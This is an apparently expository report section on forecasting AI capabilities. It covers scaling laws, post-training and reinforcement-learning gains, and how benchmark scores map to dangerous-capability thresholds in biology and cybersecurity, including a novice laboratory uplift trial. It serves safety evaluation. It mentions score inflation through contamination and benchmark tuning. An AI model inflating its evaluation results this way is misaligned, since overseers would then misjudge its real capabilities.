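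The forecast can be badly wrong if the developer assumes that the new recipe is as efficient as the old one. Suppose the developer uses Llama-2's line to forecast a score of 50% on two-digit multiplication. If the new recipe turns out to be 2.4 times as efficient, as Qwen's was, the formula gives 70%. If it is as inefficient as BLOOM's, the formula gives 12%.

The other way is to extrapolate the factors over time, using the release dates of the best models, as Govind Pimpale and colleagues later did for agent benchmarks. This requires no compute figures and accounts for gradual improvements in training recipes, but it gives the same forecast regardless of the size of the planned training run.

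The method is better suited to the later decisions. Once pretraining ends, a developer can use the new model's benchmark scores to predict the results of slower or more expensive tests, such as simulated attacks on a network. The developer would have to run the expensive test on only a small number of older models to fit the curve. Ruan and colleagues got nearly the same predictions with 12 well-chosen models as with all 47. Predictions from randomly chosen models were much worse, even with 20 models.

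### Averages and single tasks

Before this work, David Owen at Epoch AI had fitted curves relating the benchmark scores of other developers' models directly to their compute. His paper *How predictable is language model benchmark performance* covers 36 model sizes from 11 architectures, over five orders of magnitude of compute. Average scores on BIG-Bench and MMLU followed a fairly smooth S-curve, and in backtests compute predicted them moderately well. According to *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026), Owen found that an S-curve related scale to benchmark scores most accurately.

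The average score over many tasks is easier to predict than the score on a single task because some of the errors cancel. If the forecasts for 20 tasks each had a typical error of 15 points, and the errors were independent, the typical error of the average would be 15/√20, about 3.4 points. Ruan and colleagues saw signs of this effect. Compute alone predicted their individual emergent tasks poorly, but it predicted the average of BIG-Bench Hard, a set of the more difficult BIG-Bench tasks, reasonably well. Errors that all the tasks share, such as those from a misjudged training recipe, don't cancel.

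The Epoch Capabilities Index takes averaging to its limit by giving each model a single number for general ability. It works like a one-factor version of the method above:

score of model m on benchmark b = σ(a_b(c_m − d_b))

- c_m is the ability of the model.
- d_b is the difficulty of the benchmark, meaning the ability at which a model would score 50%.
- a_b is how sharply scores on the benchmark rise with ability.

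Epoch AI estimates all of these numbers together, so it can compare two models that have no tests in common, as long as other models' scores connect those tests. The index also stays useful when models reach the maximum score on an old benchmark, because harder ones can replace it.

GPT-4 scores about 126 on this scale and GPT-5 scores 150. In September 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the best score had risen by 14 points a year since September 2024. An earlier analysis found a rise of about 15 points a year after April 2024, roughly 90% faster than before. The rate before April 2024 was therefore about 8 points a year, and a forecaster who extended it from that date would have predicted scores about 7 points too low after one year and 14 after two. The trend has been steady since, but a forecaster could not tell from the index alone when the pace will next change.

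A developer also cannot use a single number to predict whether a model will cross the threshold in cybersecurity, biology or both. Ruan and colleagues got their most reliable predictions with three factors. In their formula for three-digit subtraction, the third factor has a weight of about 40 and the first, general ability, only 6, so two models with the same general ability could differ widely at subtraction.

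Other researchers have kept several factors and changed how they depend on scale. *Sloth* (2024) predicts a model's underlying skills from its number of parameters and training tokens, then predicts its benchmark scores from those skills. It fits all the benchmarks and families together, so data from other families can help predict scores for a family with few models. Because the inputs are known before training, a developer can apply it to a planned model. *A Latent Variable Framework for Scaling Laws in Large Language Models* (2025) also accounts for differences between families and correlations between benchmarks. Both still need some information about the planned model's family, and a developer with a new recipe has little.

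### The upper boundary of what a budget can reach

A safety argument depends more on how capable a model could become after good post-training than on how capable a typical model is. In *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) therefore estimated the upper edge of the scores at each level of pretraining compute. They used about 5,000 existing results from public leaderboards and their own evaluations of more than 2,000 further models. Most of these models were variants that many different people had made from the same few pretrained models.

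For each benchmark they fitted

q(C) = b + h × σ(a + β log₁₀ C)

where b is the lowest score on the curve, h is the distance from there to the ceiling, and a and β set the position and steepness of the rise. They chose the coefficients so that about 98% of models fall below the curve. To do this, they used a penalty called the pinball loss:

penalty = 0.98 × r if the model is above the curve, and 0.02 × |r| if it is below

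where r is the model's distance from the curve. A model 10 points above the curve therefore counts 49 times as much as one 10 points below it, which pushes the curve up towards the best models.

Zhang and colleagues could instead have drawn the curve through the best model at each level of compute, but that model's score may be a fluke. One variant of a one-billion-parameter Llama model scored 83% on BIG-Bench Hard, while the next-best variant scored 36%. The top variant's name begins with "Benchmaxx", which suggests it was tuned to score well on benchmarks, but they do not investigate how it got its score. The best score also tends to rise because more people try, even if the models are no better on the whole.

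The table shows the boundary at 10^24 FLOP and how well a curve fitted to models from one period described models from the next. The four periods ran from 2022 to March 2025, and the later ones lasted about three months each.

| Benchmark | What it tests | Boundary at 10^24 FLOP | Stability between periods |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | Following precise instructions | 83% | Some newer models above the curve, mainly early on |
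| BIG-Bench Hard | Varied reasoning tasks | 70% | Stable |
| MMLU-Pro | A harder version of the MMLU exam | 56% | Stable |
| MATH Level 5 | Hard competition mathematics | 54% | The curve kept moving up |
| MuSR | Reasoning in several steps | 54% | Stable |
| GPQA | Graduate-level science questions | 42% | Stable |

"Stable" here means that the share of newer models below the curve was within 2 percentage points of the intended 98%. This test can detect a curve that is too low but not one that is too high, because the share is only 2 points off even if all the new models fall below the curve. Zhang and colleagues also report that the pinball loss stayed steady on these four benchmarks, which is evidence that the curves were not much too high. Knowing the compute budget helped modestly, since on average over all six benchmarks the curve missed the intended share by 2.2 points, while a flat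 line that ignored compute missed it by 3.6.

These tests also didn't cover the case that matters most before a record-breaking run, which is extending a boundary to a compute budget nobody has used. To avoid extrapolating, Zhang and colleagues compared periods only over the range of compute that both covered. They therefore showed only that a boundary often holds through a few months of new recipes at familiar budgets.

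A leading developer's own model probably has more than a 2% chance of landing above the boundary, because the 98% describes a population that includes many hobbyists' variants, and a developer with a large post-training budget is likely to end up near the top of that population or beyond it. If the boundary at the planned compute is above the danger line, the developer has good reason to expect that its model could cross that line. A boundary below the line is much weaker evidence for an inability argument.

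Zhang and colleagues also fitted a model of how the boundary depends on model size and time. For models with 13 billion parameters, the boundary rose from 3% to 94% on MATH Level 5 over the period their data covers, and from 15% to 52% on MMLU-Pro. A developer that had relied on the early mathematics boundary to show that small models were incapable would have been wrong. The mathematics boundary rose more mostly because post-training improves mathematics scores far more than scores on tests of knowledge.

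Zhang and colleagues also extracted factors from their own table of scores. The first three explained about 95% of the variation, close to Ruan and colleagues' figure. The boundary for the first factor clearly rose with compute, but the boundaries for the other two were almost flat. Ruan and colleagues found that the lower factors did rise with compute within individual model families, though less regularly than the first. A developer could therefore forecast general ability from its compute budget with some confidence, but might have little basis for forecasting the more specialised factors, which can determine whether a model can do a particular task.

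### Leaked questions and practised tasks

All of these methods rely on published scores, which can rise for reasons unrelated to the ability the forecaster cares about. The best-known problem is contamination, where test questions leak into the training data. If a model has memorised part of MMLU, its factor scores will be too high, and so will the predictions for tasks that did not leak. Ruan and colleagues say their method does not account for this.

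Zhang and colleagues looked for contamination in the 2025 edition of AIME, a mathematics competition. Only models released after the competition, in February 2025, could have trained on its questions. The researchers compared each model's AIME score with its score on MATH-500, an older test whose questions were public before any of the models were released. Newer models did slightly better on AIME than expected from their MATH-500 scores, but with 90 models the difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.15). This result rules out a very large effect across the newer models as a whole, but not modest contamination or severe contamination in a few models.

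Ricardo Dominguez-Olmedo, Florian Dorner and Moritz Hardt described a subtler problem in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (2024). A developer can train a model on material that resembles a benchmark, such as thousands of other multiple-choice exam questions, without using any of the test questions. This is legitimate and may make the model more useful, but it makes comparisons misleading because some models have had more of this training than others. Newer models have usually had more, so part of their apparent progress comes from training for the test. Zhang and colleagues summarise the finding by saying that such training can make scores look more predictable, but the scores then partly reflect when a model was trained.

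An observational law can forecast too high or too low because of this. As an invented example, suppose older models that score 40% on an exam complete 10% of a set of hacking exercises, and those that score 60% complete 30%. If a new model reaches 60% only by practising exam questions, the law would forecast 30% on the exercises, but the model might still complete only 10%. If another developer trains its model on computer security and leaves its exam score at 40%, the law would forecast 10%, but the true figure could be far higher. A partial remedy is to give every model the same training on a task before testing it, which is practical for open models but not for a competitor's closed one.

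Another weakness is that developers of the most capable models rarely disclose how much compute they used. The S-curve from factors to tasks doesn't need this figure, which is why Ruan and colleagues could include GPT-4 and Claude 2, but the link from compute to factors does, so outsiders must estimate it or leave those models out. Even for open models, the usual formula, 6ND, covers only pretraining. Microsoft's Phi models looked exceptionally efficient in Ruan and colleagues' data, probably because the figure left out the compute that other models had used to write Phi's training text. On leaderboards of frontier models, Zhang and colleagues found that GPQA scores rose clearly with pretraining compute, but scores on MATH Level 5 and a mock AIME did not.

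The fitted weights can also reflect coincidences among the models in the table. In Ruan and colleagues' formula for three-digit subtraction, the largest weight by far, 34.27, is on XWinograd, a test of common sense in several languages. If a developer raised that score by 5 points by adding more foreign-language text to the training data, and nothing else changed, the formula would move a forecast of 50% on subtraction to 85%, even though better Persian or Japanese is unlikely to help a model subtract. The weights worked for the 2024 models because models that did well on one test tended to do well on the other, but a model trained with a new recipe might not follow that pattern.

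Ruan and colleagues tested only simple ways of prompting models and running them as agents, and left fine-tuning and heavier use of run-time compute to future work. Zhang and colleagues note that a new kind of recipe or architecture could raise their boundary at the same compute, and suggest watching for an unusual number of new models above the boundary. Forecasters can see this only after someone has trained and tested those models, which is too late for the first developer to use the new recipe or architecture.

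## How post-training changes what a forecast must cover

Until around September 2024, most developers used about 100 times as much compute for pretraining as for post-training, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025). Researchers then found ways to get much more out of reinforcement learning. This led to reasoning models, which write out long chains of steps before they answer. Epoch AI estimates that these techniques let a developer reach the same performance with roughly a tenth of the pretraining compute.

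GPT-5 shows how this can make a forecast wrong. OpenAI very likely used less compute for its final training run than for that of its predecessor, GPT-4.5, yet GPT-5 was better at many useful tasks, including coding and search. A forecaster who knew only the two compute totals would have ranked the models in the wrong order. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI got better returns from post-training a smaller model, and lacked the time, data and spare compute to do the same with a model as large as GPT-4.5. All of this rests on outside estimates, and the tenfold saving is a rough figure that varies by benchmark.

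The balance between the two budgets can also change quickly. Epoch AI mentions one estimate that developers could increase post-training compute tenfold every four months. At that rate, post-training compute would grow from 1% of the pretraining budget to 100% in eight months, and expanding it further would then take about as much compute as expanding pretraining. A forecaster needs a separate figure for each budget because the same total can produce very different models depending on how the developer divides it.

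### Gains expressed as training compute

Before reasoning models, Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, proposed a common unit for improvements made after pretraining. They asked how much more training compute a developer would have needed to get the same improvement without the technique:

compute-equivalent gain = C′/C

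C is the compute used to train the model, and C′ is the compute needed to match the model's improved score without the technique. For example, Toolformer, a 6.7-billion-parameter model trained to use tools such as a calculator and a search engine, beat the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 on several benchmarks. GPT-3 had used about 20 times as much training compute, so the gain, C′/C, was more than 20 on those benchmarks.

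The table gives some of their estimates. It lists one-time compute as a share of the original training compute, and run-time compute as a multiple of the compute used without the technique.

| Technique | Compute-equivalent gain | One-time cost | Run-time cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toolformer | Over 20 on facts, mathematics and questions about dates | About 0.1% | 1 |
| Chain-of-thought prompting | Over 9 on many benchmarks | None | 10 |
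| LATS, a software agent | Over 10 on HumanEval | None | About 80 |
| Picking the best of 100 answers with a trained verifier | Over 26 on a mathematics benchmark | About 0.05% | 200 |
| InstructGPT's fine-tuning on human preferences | Over 3,900 on following instructions, none on many language benchmarks | About 0.31% | 1 |

A forecaster can apply a post-training gain to a scaling curve by treating it as extra compute. On the Llama-2 curve for two-digit multiplication, five times the compute raises a score of 20% to about 54%, and 20 times the compute raises it to about 82%. A forecast of 20% that left out a technique equivalent to 20 times the compute would be more than 60 points too low.

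Davidson and colleagues based their estimates on results from other papers, not on experiments of their own. They could often calculate only a lower bound, and they have little confidence in any single estimate. A gain on one benchmark may also not exist on another, as the InstructGPT figures show. Gains from different techniques may overlap, so a forecaster can't simply multiply them together. Chain-of-thought prompting usually helps larger models more, so a gain measured on the current model may be too small for the next one. Ordinary training also now produces some of these gains. A reasoning model already writes out its steps, so adding the old estimate for chain-of-thought prompting would count the same improvement twice.

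### Spending more at run time

Several techniques in the table use more compute each time the model runs. Reasoning models made this routine. When OpenAI introduced o1, an early reasoning model, it published one chart of accuracy on AIME against training compute and another against run-time compute. Forethought's *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart* warns that many people misread charts like these, whose horizontal axes are logarithmic. A straight line on these charts means that each equal gain in accuracy takes several times as much compute as the one before. Suppose a model solves 40% of problems at $1 each and gains 15 points with every tenfold increase in spending. It would solve 55% at $10 and 70% at $100.

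Prices like these may be too high for everyday use but not for an attack. Someone who wants to break into a single valuable network could spend far more on one attempt than a testing team can spend on each of several hundred exercises. A forecast of a score therefore has to include the spending limit it assumes.

An agent can use extra compute on one long attempt or on many separate ones. *When Agents Slow Down* (2026) compares the two using Elo, the chess rating system, in which a 400-point lead means 10 to 1 odds of winning. Suppose one competitor keeps the best of ten independent attempts, and another, using the same agent, makes one. All eleven attempts are equally likely to be the best, so the first competitor has 10 to 1 odds of winning. Independent attempts therefore gain exactly 400 points for every tenfold increase in compute, whatever the task. If an agent gains less than this by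 continuing one attempt, the extra compute would be better used on new attempts, provided that something can pick out the best result.

### Capability at a fixed loss

These improvements add up. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* (November 2026), Ivanov estimates their combined effect on open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. He took 19 open-weight reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026, with 8 billion to a trillion parameters, and measured the loss of each model's pretrained base, corrected for the tokenizer. He then fitted a linear formula that predicts the finished model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index from that loss and the release date.

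With the loss held constant, the index rose by 6.9 points a year (95% interval 4.8 to 9.0). The best open-weight models improved by 13.3 points a year over the same period, so capability at a fixed loss rose 52% as fast as the open-weight frontier (95% interval 35% to 75%). A forecaster who estimated the relation between loss and capability in January 2025 and never updated it would have underestimated capability by about 10 points by July 2026. For comparison, GPT-4 and GPT-5 are 24 points apart. OpenAI's loss series is consistent with this, as thezvi notes that GPT-4.5 and the much later GPT-5.5 have similar losses.

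The formula fits well (R² = 0.90), and measuring the loss on web text, code or miscellaneous documents made little difference. This somewhat reduces the concern that OpenAI's series depends on having used code. But 19 models are a small sample, and Ivanov left out DeepSeek V4 Pro because it was too large for his machine. The estimate can move more when he fits the formula to a single company's models, although 52% stays within the error bars. The release date is also a proxy for everything that changed over those 18 months, including better post-training, longer reasoning and possibly more practice on benchmark-like questions.

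Ivanov is unsure whether the result applies to the closed models of the leading companies. He calculates that, if it does, a cap on loss could at most halve the speed of progress. Under such a cap, developers would presumably move money and researchers into post-training, so a forecast based on the past rate could be too low.

### The reinforcement learning curve

A developer can also forecast the effect of reinforcement learning directly. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, used an S-shaped curve:

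R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀)/(1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

- R(C) is the share of problems the model solves after reinforcement learning with compute C.
- R₀ is the share it solves at the start.
- A is the ceiling, the share it would solve with unlimited reinforcement learning.
- C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of the possible gain.
- B sets how steep the curve is.

Khatri and colleagues trained a model with 8 billion parameters on mathematics problems and tested it on 1,000 similar problems held back from training. They fitted a curve to results from the first 50,000 GPU-hours (one GPU-hour is one graphics processor running for an hour) and continued the run to 100,000. The later results closely followed the curve. With Scout, a larger mixture-of-experts model, they fitted a curve to the first 16,000 GPU-hours and predicted results up to 45,000. In three repeats of a shorter run, the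 curve's estimated ceiling varied by about 2 points either way.

The extrapolation is short compared with those for pretraining. Forecasting performance at twice the compute requires completing half of the run, so the forecast comes too late for a developer deciding whether to start. A forecaster could use a shorter trial run, but early results may be weak evidence of the ceiling. The table compares two invented curves that both start at 20% and have B = 1. One has a ceiling of 60% and a C_mid of 10,000 GPU-hours, and the other has a ceiling of 80% and a C_mid of 16,000 GPU-hours.

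| GPU-hours | Score with a 60% ceiling | Score with an 80% ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 23.6% | 23.5% |
| 2,000 | 26.7% | 26.7% |
| 4,000 | 31.4% | 32.0% |
| 20,000 | 46.7% | 53.3% |
| 100,000 | 56.4% | 71.7% |

A developer that stopped its trial at 4,000 GPU-hours would have only a 0.6-point difference to distinguish curves that end up 15 points apart.

The ceiling also depends on the training recipe. In one comparison, Khatri and colleagues computed the model's last layer at higher numerical precision, and the estimated ceiling rose from 52% to 61%. When they let the model write up to 32,000 tokens instead of 14,000, it learned more slowly at first but had a higher ceiling. Some methods that led with small amounts of compute fell behind with larger amounts. A developer could therefore forecast accurately for one recipe, switch to a better one partway through training, and end up with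 a more capable model than it had prepared for.

### Practised tasks and new ones

All of these curves measure performance on problems like the ones in training, but a safety team wants to know about tasks the model did not practise, or at least not in the same form. Khatri and colleagues found that scores on the AIME competition also rose steadily, and that a run trained on both mathematics and code followed a predictable curve in each. But in runs with small batches (fewer problems per training step), scores on outside benchmarks stopped improving while scores on problems held back from training still rose. They leave open how well their models generalise.

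Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, tested this more directly. They trained one copy of a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model on 48,000 mathematics problems and another on the same problems plus 5,000 in programming. They fitted the S-shaped curve and a straight line in the logarithm of compute to the first 200 training steps, then continued training to step 350, nearly twice the compute. The forecasts were reliable for mathematics and for the average over all benchmarks, but much less so for coding and planning.

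Over the first 200 steps, both formulas fitted almost perfectly and were often nearly indistinguishable, so the quality of the early fit did not show which one to use. Afterwards, the scores of the model trained only on mathematics stayed closer to the straight line, while the other model's scores levelled off and the straight line increasingly overestimated them.

Cheng and colleagues also trained a Gemma model on the same mathematics problems. Both models got better at mathematics, but on many other tasks one improved while the other got worse. So a developer can't assume that reinforcement learning on harmless tasks will leave a dangerous skill unchanged, or use another company's results to predict how that skill will change.

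In other settings, even the practised task can be hard to forecast. Zheng, Lyle and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws*, trained small game-playing networks at Google DeepMind on two games, Starpilot and Craftax. Average reward did not extrapolate well, because designers often set rewards by rules of thumb and rewards need not change smoothly as an agent progresses in the game. The researchers therefore compared pairs of agents on the same levels, counted which scored higher, and converted the results into Elo ratings. These ratings rose by 241 points in Starpilot and 224 in Craftax for every tenfold increase in compute, and the trend continued at up to 100 times the compute of the smaller runs.

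On the usual Elo scale, an agent trained with ten times the compute would thus beat the one trained with less about 80% of the time. A safety team can't infer from this whether either agent can complete a particular task, since two agents that both fail it can still differ in rating. In Craftax, the best network size did not grow steadily with the compute budget, and Zheng and colleagues argue against expecting scaling laws in arbitrary environments. Simulated computer networks, where a model might practise hacking, are much more complicated than either game.

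### What the base model can reveal

Once pretraining is finished, a developer no longer has to predict the loss. Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, examined how much this helps. They pretrained models with 5 million to a billion parameters on human chess games, fine-tuned them on examples of reasoning, and then used reinforcement learning on chess puzzles. Because most of their runs were too short to reveal a ceiling, they used a straight line:

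R = f(L) + g(N, T) × (log₁₀ C_RL − log₁₀ C_ref)

L is the base model's loss, N is its number of parameters, and T is the number of pretraining tokens. C_RL is the compute spent on reinforcement learning, and C_ref is a fixed reference amount of that compute. The function f gives the score when C_RL equals C_ref, and g gives the gain in score from each tenfold increase in C_RL.

Models with lower loss scored higher after reinforcement learning, and the rank correlation strengthened from 0.93 to 0.99 with more reinforcement learning. The loss predicted these scores better than it predicted scores just before reinforcement learning. Models that had seen more pretraining data also improved faster. When Shen and colleagues left out one run at a time, the formula predicted the omitted run's results well from its measured loss. They found a similar pattern in 14 checkpoints of a one-billion-parameter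 language model trained mainly on mathematical text.

This is encouraging for a developer that keeps its recipe fixed, but Ivanov's estimate shows that the relation between loss and capability shifts when recipes change. A developer would have to refit f and g on smaller models for each new post-training method. The chess formula also works only while scores are well below their maximum.

The developer can also look for abilities that the base model already has but rarely shows. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist describes prompting, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as ways to bring out capabilities that pretraining has created. If these methods did nothing more, a developer could give the base model a thousand attempts at each problem and treat the share of problems it solved at least once as an upper limit on what the model could solve after post-training.

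Cheng and colleagues' results are partly consistent with this. Reinforcement learning usually raised the success rate for a single attempt but lowered the share of problems solved at least once in 1,024 attempts. On a planning task called BoxNet, however, it raised the single-attempt rate from 3.8% to 9.9% and the share solved at least once from 34% to 51%. The model may have learned something new, or it may have become more likely to use a strategy that it had previously used less than once in a thousand attempts. Shen and colleagues similarly found that training on hard chess puzzles made some very unlikely correct moves more likely, but it also made wrong moves more likely.

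The distinction matters less to a forecaster than the result. A model's success at a task when given many attempts is good evidence that the ability is within reach, but a model that fails a thousand attempts could still gain the ability later.

### Stating the assumptions

Before pretraining, the developer has to forecast over a range of later treatments. Suppose it sees a 30% chance that it will use as much reinforcement learning as last time, a 50% chance of ten times as much, and a 20% chance of a hundred times as much. If the chance of reaching High in cybersecurity is 20%, 55% and 85% in these cases, the overall chance is

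0.3 × 20% + 0.5 × 55% + 0.2 × 85% = 50.5%

In an invented example, a forecast that assumed the same post-training as last time would have given 20%. The forecast's range should also cover post-training techniques that nobody has tried yet. Past gains at a fixed loss are a rough guide to how much these might add.

Before reinforcement learning begins, the developer can narrow this range considerably by taking measurements. It knows the base model's loss, can sample many attempts at each test, and can make short trial runs. It also controls how much reinforcement learning the model gets, so if the forecast covers only ten times as much, the developer can commit to stopping there and making a new forecast before going further.

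Each forecast should therefore say what elicitation it assumes, meaning the methods that people will use to bring out the model's abilities. At a minimum, this includes:

- the compute for reinforcement learning and the kinds of task in it
- the tools and agent software available to the model
- the spending limit for each attempt
- the number of attempts, and how someone would recognise a successful one
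- the date until which the forecast applies

"A 30% chance of completing the network exercise" is too vague to check. A usable forecast would be "a 30% chance that by next December, the model completes the exercise at least once in ten attempts, with the best public agent software and at most $5,000 per attempt." If the model then succeeds at $50,000 per attempt, the forecast was not necessarily wrong, but the developer can see that it left out a case that might matter.

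The forecast includes a date because agent software keeps improving after a model's release. Davidson and colleagues note that LATS outperformed earlier agents and that researchers often combine several techniques. Many people can afford to make such improvements. The compute for training GPT-4 cost an estimated $50 million or so, so fine-tuning with 0.1% of that compute would cost about $50,000. Once a developer releases a model's weights, it can't control who modifies the model or withdraw it.

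Davidson and colleagues, like Buhl and colleagues, suggest a safety buffer to allow for such gains. The buffer may have to be large. Suppose that a score of 50% on some test would be dangerous, that the test follows the same curve as the multiplication example, and that the developer expects later techniques to improve the model as much as a 20-fold increase in training compute would. The model could then score at most about 5% at release. If the developer expected the equivalent of a fivefold increase, the limit would be about 17%.

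New agent software can use up this margin without any change to the model. The developer can check for this by running its released models with the new software, which costs far less than training. If a released model's score jumps, the forecast for its successor is out of date, even if pretraining is going as planned.

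## From test scores to dangerous-capability levels

Forecasting a model's test scores isn't enough to tell a developer which capability level the model will reach, because developers define the levels by the harm a model would make possible. In its *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI places a model at High in biology and chemistry if it gives novices (anyone with a basic technical background in the subject) meaningful help to create a known threat, compared with the tools available in 2021. Nobody can test this directly without coming close to causing the harm, so testers use proxy tasks, and someone has to decide which scores would mean that the model has crossed the threshold.

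### From threshold to test

OpenAI begins with automated tests and sets an "indicative threshold" for each one in advance, which is a score suggesting that the model may have reached a capability level. These thresholds are convenient for a forecaster because they use the same units as the forecast. If the model scores below them, the company may conclude that it has not reached the High capability level. The company can also order "deep dives", such as expert red-teaming or laboratory studies, to check what the automated scores mean.

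The automated biology tests cover five stages of making a weapon, from the first idea to its release, and include questions about troubleshooting laboratory work. OpenAI also tests whether a model can use relevant tools itself, for example to order materials online. The framework uses biology as its example and refers readers to the reports on individual models for more detail. In cybersecurity, developers typically use capture-the-flag exercises, according to *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), a report from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for frontier developers. In these exercises, a competitor breaks into a system set up for the purpose and retrieves hidden text.

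| | High in biology and chemistry | High in cybersecurity |
|---|---|---|
| Harm in the definition | Novices create a known threat with the model's help | The model automates whole operations against reasonably hardened targets, or automates finding and exploiting operationally relevant flaws |
| Typical proxy tasks | Questions about the five stages, laboratory troubleshooting, use of tools | Capture-the-flag exercises |
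| What the proxy tasks leave out | Whether a novice could carry out the advice by hand, and could get materials and a laboratory | How the model would do against real targets that nobody prepared for an exercise |
| Terms that require judgement | "Meaningful" help | "Reasonably hardened", "operationally relevant" |

The gap between test and harm is wider in biology than in cybersecurity. A model that breaks into a realistic test network has done, on a small scale, what the cyber definition describes, while a model that answers questions about laboratory work has only shown knowledge, and a person would still have to carry out the experiments.

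The Frontier Model Forum describes three ways to assess a model, which differ in cost and in how closely they resemble the harm:

- Relative assessments compare the model's benchmark scores with those of an earlier model that the developer has already judged safe. They take days.
- Bottleneck assessments test a specific skill that experts think is holding attackers back. They take from a few days to a couple of weeks.
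- Threat simulations have people or models carry out a large part of an attack in a safe form. When people take part, a control group works without the model. The Frontier Model Forum considers these the most direct measure of risk, but too expensive to run on every model.

The forecasting methods for benchmark scores apply most easily to the relative assessments, which resemble the harm least. Developers can use the simulations to calibrate the cheaper tests. For example, if novices in the simulations succeeded only with models that scored above 80% on some exam, a developer could use 80% as its indicative threshold.

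### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

By 2025, leading models outperformed experts on tests of biological knowledge, protocol development and troubleshooting. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) examined whether these scores meant the models could help beginners in a real laboratory. They recruited 153 people with minimal laboratory experience and randomly split them into two groups. Seventy-seven could use the internet and the then-current models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the usual safety classifiers. The other 76 could use only the internet, with language models blocked.

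Participants worked alone for up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. Their five tasks together modeled the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence, using a type of virus that does not cause disease. The main measure was how many people completed the three core tasks (growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus). Four people with language models completed them (5.2%), as did five people with only the internet (6.6%). The ratio of the two success rates was 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62.

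Hong and colleagues suggest several reasons for the gap between benchmarks and practice. Experts write the benchmark questions in technical language, but a novice may not know what to ask or may not notice a wrong answer. Participants got usable instructions for growing cells, but the models often made mistakes on the DNA task. Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single model, perhaps because some laboratory skills are easier to learn by watching. People who used the models more did no better at growing cells than those who used them less.

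The models may still have helped. So few people finished the core tasks that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. In the cell task, 68.8% of people succeeded with language models and 55.3% without (p = 0.059). Hong and colleagues also divided the work into 22 smaller steps, and the group with models had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. All-or-nothing scoring can therefore hide gradual progress in people as well as in models. In an unplanned analysis, they pooled the tasks and estimated that language models multiplied the success rate on a typical task by 1.42. The 95% interval, 0.74 to 2.62, includes both a small reduction and more than a doubling.

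The result is also specific to the models of mid-2025, and Hong and colleagues warn against using it to estimate the worst case. Better models, software designed for laboratory work, or more training in using these tools could help more. The organisers made the task easier than a real attack by supplying the laboratory and materials, but harder by barring participants from studying at home or asking other people for help.

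Before the results came in, a panel of subject experts and superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions) forecast a success rate of 12% with the internet and 27% with language models. At 27%, about 21 of the 77 people would have finished, but only four did. The panel clearly overestimated how many novices would succeed. It may not have overestimated how much the models helped, because the ratio between its two forecasts, 2.25, is inside the trial's interval. Someone who forecasts harm from a benchmark score can misjudge how hard the task is for people or how much the model helps them.

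### Predicting uplift from benchmarks

Human trials take months, and developers release models faster than that. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, propose using past trials to predict the results for new models. They measure a model's effect by an uplift ratio:

U = performance of people with the model / performance of people without it

A ratio of 1 means the model makes no difference. They would then fit a regression of the form

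U ~ β₁BM₁ + β₂BM₂ + … + βₙBMₙ

where each BM is the model's score on a public benchmark, and each β is the change in uplift that goes with a change in that score. A developer could then estimate uplift from cheap tests, and save human trials for spot checks and for models whose predicted uplift exceeds a preset limit. It could also enter forecast scores before training the model. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest choosing different benchmarks for each risk, such as general coding and exploit-writing for cybersecurity.

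The idea resembles Ruan and colleagues' method of using benchmark scores to predict performance on agent tasks, except that the outcome is human performance. But Vaccaro and colleagues do not fit their regression to any data, and the results they collected would hardly support one. Their review lists nine public evaluations of people using language models for harmful tasks. Four of these give no ratio, and only one has open data. No evaluation gives ratios for more than three models. With three points, a forecaster could fit a line to one benchmark but could barely test the line's predictions.

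The measurements are also noisy. Anthropic's report on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, as cited in the review, gives a figure of 2.1 for drafting plans to acquire biological weapons, while a later Anthropic report gives 1.5 for the same model on the same kind of task. That gap is about as large as some of the differences between models. A regression would need many models of varying ability, all tested on the same task with similar participants and a control group. Ten models and a control group, each with 77 people as in the larger group of the laboratory trial, would require 847 participants. If success rates were as low as in that trial, each ratio would still be very uncertain.

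The ratio is hard to use when people rarely succeed without a model. If nobody in the control group succeeds, U is infinite, and Vaccaro and colleagues would treat this as a sign that the model gives people a new capability, though it could also be chance. If 1% of novices can do a task unaided, a control group of 76 has a 47% chance of producing no successes, and a single success in the group using the model would then look like a new capability.

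The outcome in such a trial is itself a proxy, because researchers can't ask participants to make a weapon. Vaccaro and colleagues propose describing each task by features such as the expertise and time it requires, and then checking whether uplift on one task predicts uplift on similar ones. In their detailed protocol, a proxy is good enough if the correlation is at least 0.25, but a correlation of 0.25 explains only about 6% of the variation in uplift on the target task. Elsewhere they suggest that a proxy should explain more than 25% of the variation, which is stricter but could still leave most of it unexplained. They describe the protocol as an example for others to refine.

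### Scores that stop being informative

A benchmark is saturated when the best models get nearly everything right. Suppose scores follow the usual S-shaped curve and ability rises in equal steps from one model to the next. Successive models might score 50%, 73%, 88%, 95%, 98% and 99%, so the first step adds 23 points and the last adds about one. On a test with 100 questions, a score of 98% has a standard error of 1.4 points, so the developer could not tell the last two models apart. The developer would learn just as little about a model's ability from a forecast of 98%, even if the forecast were exactly right.

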